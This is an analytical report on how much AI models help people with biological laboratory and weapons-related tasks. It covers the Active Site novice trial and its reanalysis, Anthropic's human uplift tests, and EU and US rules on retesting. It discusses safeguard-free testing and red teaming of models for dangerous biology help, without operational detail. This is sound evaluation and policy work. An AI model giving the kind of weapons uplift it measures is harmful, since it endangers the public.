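During the trial, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute about collecting predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the resulting survey of 77 people. The 17 virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate. Their median forecasts were that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. The 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, expected about 8% and 16%. The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell in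 between.

The virologists predicted the effect of AI more accurately than the difficulty of the tasks. Dividing their two median forecasts gives an uplift ratio of about 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate, whereas the superforecasters' medians give about 2. The groups were small and their answers varied a lot, so this may be luck.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Learning the trial's result led 26 of them to lower their estimate and nine to raise it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about an imaginary repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, and the median estimate for that case was 0.7%. The forecasters thus treated laboratory uplift as relevant to real-world risk but not proportional to it, since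 a fivefold uplift only about doubled their original estimate.

### Which models and tools the result covers

At the start, the AI arm could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4-series models. GPT-5 was available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The developers' safety classifiers were off. Participants could use the models only during sessions, on laptops and phones supplied for the study.

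It is unclear whether participants could use research or agent modes. Hong and colleagues define access by model family. Participants could use anything in the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, while firewalls blocked other AI products, such as Grok and GitHub Copilot. Their definition doesn't mention deep research, which was already on sale, or ChatGPT agent, which launched three weeks into the trial, so a developer can't tell from it whether the result covers only chat or partly covers newer tools. Active Site kept the chat logs, so it may be able to find out which participants used which tools.

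Besides their warning about added tools, Hong and colleagues caution that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". They note that biology-specific systems released since the trial make fewer mistakes when analysing DNA sequences and writing protocols.

The participants seem to have left some of the models' abilities unused. According to the paper, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though photographs of cells or equipment are an obvious thing to ask a chatbot about. That figure may be too high, because the researchers could count uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's models, and Claude produced about a quarter of the text participants generated with AI. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

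Neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images predicted success at keeping cells alive, so the data don't support the conclusion that heavier use would have produced more uplift. This comparison is weak, though, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. A trial that randomly gave some participants much more training in using AI would be a better test.

### The case for hands-on skill

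One explanation for the low success rates is tacit knowledge, the important details of a craft that nobody writes down. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an online essay, describes how biologists learn such details by watching someone else and then teach them to the next person. According to the essay, AI makes a large difference if the hard part of a biological project is finding information, but it can contribute less, at least for now, if the hard part is carrying out procedures that depend on feel and judgement.

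Some of the trial's findings fit this view. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a movement should look. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI arm's disappointment to the models' limits rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

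The task results fit this explanation less well. Researchers had thought that people learn to keep cells alive from a mentor, because the work depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55% of novices managed it with only the internet, and it was the core task with the clearest sign of benefit from AI. Novices did much worse at joining DNA, which begins with a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer. When planning the trial, the team assumed that 53% of the internet-only group would succeed with the cells, which was about right, and that 58.5% would succeed at joining DNA, but only 18% did.

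General reasoning ability also seems to have mattered. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a nonverbal reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of keeping their cells alive. This suggests that working out what to do was part of the difficulty, even in a task known for requiring manual skill, though participants took the test at the end of the study.

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials in the DNA task. The AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. In his February post for METR, Righetti wrote that it was hard to search hundreds of pages of records for the models' mistakes. Nobody had yet counted how many participants such mistakes might have stopped.

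### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND did that count for one step of the DNA task and published the results in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) on November 6, 2026, more than a year after the trial ended. The audit was not fully independent, because staff from both organisations had helped with the original trial, but its conclusion complicates the original account.

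Before starting practical work on the DNA task, participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. According to the original records, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and the researchers classed 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task. It looked as though the other 44 had what they needed but couldn't carry out the work, which would make manual skill the main obstacle.

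The problem was that many people had requested several components, with the correct ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Their counts divide the AI arm as follows:

| What happened in the DNA task | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
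| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable combination but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 people were trying a combination that could not have worked, however skilled they were in the laboratory. Only 29 had a workable combination, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Based on the original records, the success rate would have been 21% (12 of 56).

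The transcripts showed that models frequently gave incorrect advice, but they may not have misled all 31 people. Some people may have left out information the model needed, ignored a correct answer or made their own choice. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that model mistakes may partly explain the low uplift. Their counts suggest that practical skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable combination still failed, but the counts can't show whether bad advice about later steps caused some of those failures.

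The counts also cover only the AI arm, so we can't tell from them whether AI made people's choices better or worse than internet search did. The internet arm succeeded at the DNA task slightly more often, so its members can't have been doing much worse overall.

### If everyone had received correct advice

A rough projection shows how much the mistakes could have mattered. Suppose that correct advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to use a workable combination, and that they had then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did:

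12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

60 × 41% ≈ 25

About 25 people in the AI arm would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That is 32% of the arm, compared with 18% of the internet arm, so the uplift ratio for this task would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85.

Nobody measured this effect, and the projection may well be too high. The 29 people weren't a random sample of the 60. Someone careful enough to choose the right components, or to notice that a chatbot's suggestion made no sense, is probably more careful in the laboratory too. If the other 31 had succeeded half as often as the 29, the total would have been about 18. The 41% is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people. Its 95% interval is roughly 25% to 60%, which would put the total between 15 and 36.

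Two effects could offset the selection problem. With better advice, people who spent weeks on a combination that couldn't work would have had more time to practise with one that could. Better advice might also have helped some of the 17 who never requested materials. These effects seem less certain than the selection problem, though, and the projection already assumes perfect advice that everyone follows.

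Even so, the projection matters to anyone applying the trial's result to newer products. Going from 12 successes to 25 multiplies the success rate by about 2.1, slightly more than the factor of 1.9 that new tools could add before reaching the safety limit of 5 in the earlier example. Better advice on a single decision could therefore use up the whole margin for this kind of task.

### Whether newer models give better advice

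Rodriguez and colleagues also compared advice from mid-2025 and 2026 models. They found that the older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones did not. The older models also handled badly written questions much worse, a serious weakness when the user is a novice. They therefore suggest that a future trial could find more uplift.

RAND's DNA design tests also support this. Newer models avoided a small mistake that o3 and Claude Opus 4 kept making, and Active Site's participants had access to both of those older models from the first day. If code execution explains why tools helped models work with DNA sequences, as Laurent and colleagues think, a mid-2025 model that could run code might also have avoided some of the errors that a chat-only model made. Finding out which kind the participants used would require checking the logs.

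The comparison of models works like a bridging test, except that it weakens the older result instead of supporting it. Like other bridging tests, it checks the advice but not what a person does with it. The researchers chose the DNA step because they expected models to be able to help there, so the improvement may be smaller for advice on practical technique. A novice might also get the right components from a newer model and still get stuck at a later step.

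Recent benchmarks don't close this gap. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) gives models a single fixed request to plan this kind of DNA work, whereas a scientist would usually ask follow-up questions and report what went wrong. Its designers say it doesn't directly measure whether models improve laboratory results, because a simulator can't reproduce every difference in materials and handling.

The division between advice and manual skill may also become less clear. A chatbot that can look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong does part of a mentor's job. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments, often with ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in some areas. Automation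 could also remove some of the manual work. In tests for *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully in all three attempts, after people had pointed out the model's programming errors.

The 2025 result offers much less reassurance about a product built on 2026 models than its headline suggests. Many novices with a workable plan still failed, but a developer can no longer cite the trial as showing that a lack of manual skill would hold novices back whatever the model told them.

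After learning the 2025 result, but before the reanalysis, the forecasters expected slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. If better advice doubled the number who completed the DNA task, as in the projection, and the number who completed all three core tasks also doubled, about eight of the 77 people would complete all three. That is 10%, close to the forecast for 2030.

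A repeat trial of the same size would probably miss an effect like that. Researchers would need more than 800 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 10%. Testing the DNA task alone would be a more practical way to find out whether advice was the obstacle, since about 150 people per arm would be enough to detect the difference between 18% and 32%.

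## What developers promise to retest and what they have retested

Repeating the 2025 laboratory trial would settle more than arguing about its age, but developers mostly decide for themselves when to retest, under safety policies they write. Anthropic has reported tests with people in a series of system cards since May 2025, so readers can compare its retesting rules with what it has repeated, changed and dropped.

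### When Anthropic has to reassess a model

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, required the company to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular AI Safety Level. Its system cards therefore concentrated on whether test results could "rule out" a dangerous capability. The third version of the policy still requires Anthropic to address whether a model crosses thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, but the company now puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which it sets out in regular Risk Reports on all its models.

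A new model can trigger a further assessment between reports. Under the rule as Anthropic described it in April, the company must publish a discussion of how a new model changes the analysis if it releases one "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report. By June, according to Anthropic (2026), the comparison was with every model whose risks it had publicly analysed.

This difference could matter when models improve in small steps. If "significantly" meant 10 points on some scale and each release gained 6, the second release after a Risk Report would trigger the April rule, but not the June rule if Anthropic had chosen to publish even a brief analysis of the first release. The company doesn't seem to have used this loophole, since its Mythos cards from April to September all include an analysis.

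Both versions of the rule refer to models. Adding a browser or an agent to an existing model doesn't create a new model, so the wording doesn't clearly require a new assessment. The regular Risk Reports could still cover such a change, but only after a delay. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another in August, which covered its models and actions as of July 15. If it keeps to six-month intervals, a tool launched on July 16 would first appear in a report the following February, unless a system card for a new model covered it sooner.

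Anthropic sometimes takes deployment conditions into account. When it released Fable 5 to the public in June, it considered two routes to harm that had not applied to Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. Both involved the model itself misbehaving rather than people misusing it. OpenAI has gone further on tools. It gave deep research and ChatGPT agent their own biological risk ratings, but ran no human trial of either product without its safeguards.

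Anthropic does not promise a human trial for every model either. In September, it listed uplift trials among its sources of evidence but said it may omit them for some models that "do not push the frontier", because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It may also spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This follows from the precautionary approach, which makes another trial with novices less likely to change what a developer does.

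The thresholds have changed too. In April, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic said that many models already did this on a very literal reading, and that it would probably revise the wording. By June, a model reached CB-2 only if it could stand in for the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy. "Below CB-2" therefore meant different things in April and June, so a trial that supports the April claim doesn't automatically support the June one.

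### Anthropic's tests with people

Several of the tests below are not uplift trials as defined here, because Anthropic describes no control arm for them. The dates are those of the system cards.

| Model and date | Task | People | Result | New or repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Groups of 8 to 10, including an internet-only group | 2.53 times the control group's performance with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 | Similar task to one used with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
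| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Written laboratory protocol for a known virus | 10 with the model | 6.6 critical failures out of 18 | Repeated from Opus 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Same protocol | 12 with the model, 6 with the internet only | 4.3 critical failures with the model | Repeated |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Plan for a biological catastrophe | 10 with the model | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | Graders compared it with earlier models |
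| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Plan for a biological catastrophe | Five teams of three | No plan free of critical gaps | Repeated with teams; protocol trial dropped |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Plan involving a novel chemical agent | 7 chemists with the model, 3 with the internet only | "Significant uplift", without scores | Not in the April card |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Defence against an engineered crop disease | Six pairs | Two of three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair | Not in the April card |
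| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Same crop disease | Five pairs | Specialists slightly ahead | Repeated; both weapons-planning trials dropped |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Two research scenarios | 16 in each | Most said they couldn't have finished without the model | Different scenarios from September |

In the 2025 trial, contractors had up to two days to write their plans, which the consultancy Deloitte graded against a detailed rubric. The treatment arm used Claude with its safeguards removed, according to the Future of Life Institute. A result obtained without safeguards is easier to reuse because it stays valid when the developer adjusts a filter. But with only 8 to 10 people per group, uplift ratios such as 1.7 and 2.5 are hard to tell apart, so this trial alone gave Anthropic little basis for protecting Opus 4 more strictly than Sonnet 4.

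Anthropic gave the model search and research tools in its April, June and September 2026 trials, so these results apply better to a product with a browser than the 2024 results do. Anthropic doesn't list a coding agent or links to outside software among the participants' tools, so the results may still understate what a customer can do with the full product.

### Three rounds of the virology trial

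The protocol trial comes closest in the series to a single human trial repeated as models improved. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours of working time to write a complete laboratory method. Graders then checked it for 18 mistakes, any one of which would have made the whole procedure fail. In April, Anthropic decided in advance that it would consider the result notable if participants with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of these critical failures.

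Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, well short of that mark. They did better than those using Opus 4.6, who averaged 6.6, and significantly better than the internet-only group. But people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so they also did better than the Opus 4.6 group. Either of two differences from a cleaner comparison could explain this: the two Opus groups had only ten people each, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete their 16 hours while the others had three. A developer who looked only at the two Opus results might have concluded that uplift was falling, even though it rose soon afterward with Mythos Preview.

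Anthropic doesn't say whether it recruited the six internet-only participants for the April trial or reused results from earlier in the year. It says it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. That fixed baseline keeps gradual increases in uplift from going unnoticed. But an internet-only group in 2026 doesn't show what people could do in 2023. If these participants saw AI summaries in their search results, their protocols would probably have been better than a 2023 group's, and the measured uplift would have been too low.

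Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview as an agent with more tools and no human participant. Its five protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, and their scores fell between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the scores of people using the model. *Section 2*, an online summary of this part of the card, gives the agent's mean score as 0.68 and the control participants' as 0.27, a ratio of about 2.5. So for this written task, a biologist with 16 hours added little to what the agent could do alone. Because the agent had more tools as well as no user, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. But it suggests that a trial of people chatting with the model would not greatly understate an agent's ability at this task. Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and carrying it out in a laboratory.

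### A bridging test inside the system card

Human trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic has had to start them before a model is finished. For Mythos Preview, participants used an earlier snapshot, a version saved during training. Anthropic then ran a bridging test over a gap of weeks instead of years. It compared the snapshots on automated tests and concluded that the earlier one had dangerous capabilities similar to those of the released model.

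The April results also suggest that some automated tests detect little of the difference between models. On two long virology tasks that the models did alone, Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.6 (0.81 to 0.79 and 0.94 to 0.91), though the gap was wider on a third test, with questions about images (0.57 to 0.48). Yet people using Mythos Preview made 35% fewer critical errors than people using Opus 4.6. Similar scores for two snapshots therefore don't show that people would do equally well with both. Anthropic's assumption is still reasonable, because two versions of one model probably differ less than two different models do.

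In June, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on the same virology tasks, below Mythos Preview on both, but a Deloitte panel of experts found the new model better overall. Anthropic did not treat the drop as a real loss of ability, explaining that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earn points. That is plausible, but a developer using these scores as a bridge would have to judge which changes in score to believe, and might believe the reassuring ones more readily.

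It is unclear which version of Mythos 5.1 some results describe. Anthropic states in its summary that every evaluation in the section used the final snapshot. A few pages later, it says that the uplift trials, some automated tests, and red teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model, used an earlier version without safeguards. The second account is more detailed and probably correct. Anthropic describes the earlier snapshot as representative, but a reader who saw only the summary would think that no evidence was needed to link these results to the final version.

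### From novices to expert teams

After April, Anthropic's human tests focused more on whether a model can replace rare experts, which is the CB-2 question. The June card no longer lists the virology trial, which tested whether models help people with a known pathogen. One likely reason is that Anthropic already treated its strongest models as CB-1 and protected them accordingly. The change ended the only series in which people did the same task with three successive models.

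In the June chemistry trial, seven chemists worked with Mythos 5 and a control group of three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but gives no scores for either group. If all seven had outscored all three, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 120. If a single control participant had outscored three of the seven, the probability of a lead at least as large would be about 6%, which most researchers would call a null result. A trial this small can detect a very large difference but provides almost no information about its size.

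For the crop disease exercise, biologists worked in pairs with people skilled at using language models. Some pairs had a plant disease specialist, and others had a biologist from another field. Every pair had the model, so the exercise measured whether it closed the gap between specialists and other biologists, not how much it helped compared with the internet. The task was to devise a defence instead of a weapon, which made the exercise safer to run. Anthropic used the finished Mythos 5 because it was unlikely to refuse.

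In June, generalists took the top two places among the six pairs, which Anthropic called its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. This would happen one time in five if specialists had no advantage. In September, with Mythos 5.1, specialist pairs did slightly better on average, though a generalist pair beat one of them on every measure and the graders couldn't reliably tell generalists' work from specialists'. These results don't show that Mythos 5.1 helps generalists less than Mythos 5 did, because with only five or six pairs, one unusually good team can reverse the result.

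Anthropic's experts noticed that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and revised them readily when challenged, so people who knew what to challenge caught more of its errors. Anthropic also had a group of its science fellows try to design a dangerous agent. The model contributed much of the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The model's optimistic planning might limit how much it helps novices, but a later product that checks its own plans could remove that limit.

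The November tests of Mythos 5.2 were larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. In September, seven of nine participants had said the same about the crop disease task. These shares, from 78% to 88%, are too close together to show whether the models differ.

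People can also be wrong about what they could have done alone, as the internet arm's growing faith in AI during the Active Site trial suggests. Graders' estimates have a similar problem. Graders estimated that reproducing the November submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In June, the figure for the crop disease plans had been 72.5. These estimates depend on how much work the task requires as well as on what the model contributes. Because the June task was different, its higher figure doesn't show that Mythos 5 helped far more than its successors.

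The teams in November also reported significant operational problems. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as attributing these to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model. If a faulty file viewer or search tool delayed the teams by several hours, Anthropic could raise uplift and make the result out of date by repairing the tool, without changing the model. No submission had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility by then, but that score doesn't show how much of the shortfall a repair would remove. Repeating the exercise with the same model after the repair would provide the evidence on tools that trials have so far lacked.

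Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but asks what result would have put it above. In April, Anthropic had set thresholds for several tests. Besides the one for the protocol trial, it said it would treat a top rating from at least a third of the expert red team, and no fewer than three people, as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability. Its accounts of the human tests in June and September give no such thresholds. Without one, each new result can look like a modest improvement on the last, with no agreed point at which the improvements would change the conclusion.

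### Models that inherit a conclusion

Anthropic released several other models between these tests, and it could assess them partly by comparing them with stronger ones. It judged in June that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, and found in July that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. If the comparison is right, a weaker model with the same tools should give people no more help. This reasoning fails if the weaker model has better tools, or if it is weaker on average but stronger at the one step where people get stuck.

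Opus 5.5 was a harder case because it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. But Anthropic found only modest differences between the two models across the chemical and biological tests, and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Checking those weaknesses is better than comparing overall scores, because they were the reason for the earlier conclusion. If Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace an expert because it rarely had new ideas, a model that searches faster but is equally unoriginal probably can't either.

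A chain of such comparisons can hide the cumulative effect that worried OpenAI about ChatGPT agent. In September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable than Mythos 5, then judged Opus 5.5 modestly different from Mythos 5.1. If each of five releases raised a team's chance of success by a tenth, a test with 16 people would almost certainly miss each increase, but together they would raise the chance by about 60%. A developer can reduce this problem by comparing every new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that went through a large trial.

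Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Tests of Mythos, the less protected version, can therefore show what Fable could do if someone got past its safeguards, but only if customers of both have the same tools. These tests don't measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards, which Anthropic has to establish separately.

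### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September, outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but objected to how the company had reached that conclusion. The finding depended heavily on subjective ratings, perhaps from fewer than ten experts. Only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero.

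That disagreement shows how much the result can depend on which experts are on the panel. Under the rule Anthropic had set in April, at least three experts had to give the top rating, so a panel of three would have had to be unanimous. A model that gave two of them exceptional help but was useless to the third, perhaps because of how that person asked questions, would not have met the threshold.

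The reviewers also found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities. An outside firm, Frontier Design Group, did work on the crop disease exercise and give its own interpretation of the results, and independent experts graded the submissions. But they saw only that exercise, and the decision about CB-2 rested on all the evidence, including some that Anthropic did not publish. The reviewers wanted a third party to see all the evidence, question the company and publish a conclusion.

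The reviewers' third criticism was that tests needing many hours of expert time may become impractical or go out of date as models improve faster and developers have less time before each release. Companies also use powerful models internally before releasing them, so a human test finished by launch may still be too late to cover that internal use. The reviewers recommended more experts and new automated tests, which would still need to be checked against human results.

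The reviewers also questioned whether the existing automated tests measured the model's full ability. In one test, models and people designed RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources of Mythos 5.1, whose allowance of a million tokens would have cost a customer about $50. If a larger allowance would have raised the score, the test understated what a well-funded team could get from the same model. A test like this can go out of date when prices fall, even if the model and its tools stay the same.

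### How other developers compare

In July 2025, an index from the Future of Life Institute checked seven developers for human uplift trials and credited only Anthropic with one. The other six were DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. OpenAI and Meta had each reported a trial in 2024, so the index can't have been counting every trial a company had ever run. It better indicates how few companies were testing their current products with people. On that reading, OpenAI and Meta had each run one trial and then released several stronger models without a comparable one.

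OpenAI published its ChatGPT agent quizzes the same month, and Reflection AI has since drawn partly on a human uplift study for its Beam model. Amazon, which was not in the index, tested far more people in its one trial than Anthropic did in all the table's 2026 tests combined. It also retested its model after adding safeguards.

Anthropic reported small human tests for four Mythos models in about seven months, more often than the two large trials a year that Righetti proposes. It could test this often because each test took participants days instead of weeks and involved only writing and computer work. The company said in April that it was supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. Frequent small tests work well for detecting new kinds of help, such as help that lets a team of generalists match specialists, but ruling out a doubling of people's success rate takes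 hundreds of participants.

Developers without trials of their own can still use other people's. The Active Site trial and Zhang and colleagues' study both covered several companies' models, but participants could switch between models, so neither study measured each company's separately. A developer whose model was included can say that the whole set gave novices little extra success at the laboratory tasks, but not how much its own model contributed or what would happen if that model alone gained an agent.

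## What governments and outside evaluators have done

The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules that limit developers' choice of when to report on a changed product. The EU's rules list new tools as a possible reason to reassess a model, while the two state laws largely leave developers to decide whether a new tool counts.

A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. A developer releases a chat-only model on January 11, 2027, citing a trial in which 10% of novices succeeded at a task without the model and 15% with it. On June 14, the developer plans to add an agent mode that browses the web, runs code and works for hours without supervision. It doesn't retrain the model or change the safeguards.

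### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which includes the risk of helping people carry out biological attacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these companies a voluntary way to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have signed it, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

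A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable by the time it releases the model. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples of such changes include giving the model more tools and changing how it fits into other software. When a deliberate change triggers the update, the company must complete a full risk assessment before customers get the change.

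In the invented case, the agent mode is a deliberate change that gives the model new tools, so the outcome depends on whether the change materially undermines the January explanation. It probably does if that explanation relied on the trial, because nobody in the trial had an agent. The developer would then have to finish its reassessment by June 14. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so testing would have to start by about May 17. If the January explanation relied on safeguards that also cover the agent, the developer would have a better case for leaving the report unchanged.

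The reassessment doesn't have to include human participants. The Code lists uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming among its example methods, and lets companies reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The developer could reasonably reuse the finding that 10% of novices succeeded without the model, but would struggle to justify applying the 15% figure to the agent. Four weeks is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, so the developer would probably test the agent on its own and use the results to argue what people could do with it.

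The Code should make this last-minute problem less common, because companies must test a model with tools that match its expected use, including integrations they are planning or considering. If the developer in the invented trial was already considering an agent mode in January, it should have tested one then. The first Model Report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the company's explanation would no longer hold. If the developer had listed the ability to run code as one such condition in January, it would find it harder to argue in June that adding this ability was unimportant.

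Even if the developer decides that the agent mode doesn't undermine its explanation, it must send the AI Office an updated report by July 11, because companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, what its tools and set-up let it do) haven't changed, but the agent mode rules out that exception.

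Another exception applies if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, put the gap between releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 family at roughly six weeks. If a company released a more capable model every six weeks, a randomly timed deadline would fall less than a month before the next release about 70% of the time. The new model would need its own report, though, so the exception should delay scrutiny only by weeks.

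Regular updates also help when a company adds many tools gradually. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, along with a plugin that connects OpenAI's coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. A company that added 50 tools one at a time might judge each too minor for an update, but in a six-monthly report it would have to assess their combined effect.

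Under the Code, a company may have to update its report even if its product hasn't changed, for example when a development materially undermines an evaluation's external validity (how well the result applies outside the test). The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the Active Site trial could be such a development for a company that had cited the trial as evidence that a lack of manual skill would stop novices.

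The Code also has a kind of bridging test, which lets a company skip outside evaluation and the six-monthly updates if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm. There must also be no known difference, including in tools, that could foreseeably add material risk. An agent mode would probably fail this comparison with the chat-only version, since tools raised models' scores on many biology tasks in *LABBench2*.

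For models that pass, the comparison has the usual weakness of benchmarks, and the reference model may never have been thoroughly assessed. Any model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Several models from the Active Site trial could qualify.

Much depends on whether the AI Office can check what companies decide is "material". In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody at the office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. Outsiders may not be able to check either, because companies only have to publish a summary of a Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce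 the risks.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The enacted text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't define "substantially modified", but each developer with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified.

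The law can reasonably be read either way on whether an agent mode counts as a modification. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and its examples of modifications, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, are both further training. The developer in the invented case did neither. But the law also refers to modified "versions" and requires a transparency report to state a model's intended uses, and a report that describes a chatbot does not adequately describe an agent that works unsupervised.

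The answer depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. If it promised a new report only after further training raises the model's benchmark scores by a set amount, it would not have to publish one on June 14. If it promised a report whenever a model gains the ability to act on its own, it would have to publish one by that day. The law appears to allow either promise. A developer must follow its framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to quietly drop an inconvenient promise just before a launch.

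The law requires a large developer's report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it doesn't specify how recent the assessments must be or which tools they must cover. The developer could therefore publish a new report on June 14 that cites the old chat-only trial as its main evidence about the agent.

However, the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. If the developer wrote that the old trial had shown the agent to be safe, without mentioning that participants had only a chatbot, a court might well find that misleading. Stating the trial's date and the tools participants had would be much safer, both legally and for readers.

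The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer could therefore argue that a browser mostly finds public information, so what it returns doesn't count. This argument is weaker for a product that also corrects a user's mistakes, combines scattered sources or carries out steps itself. The exclusion also implies that developers should compare their products with search engines that don't use AI to summarise results.

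California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers it covers. The list of terms to review doesn't include "substantially modified."

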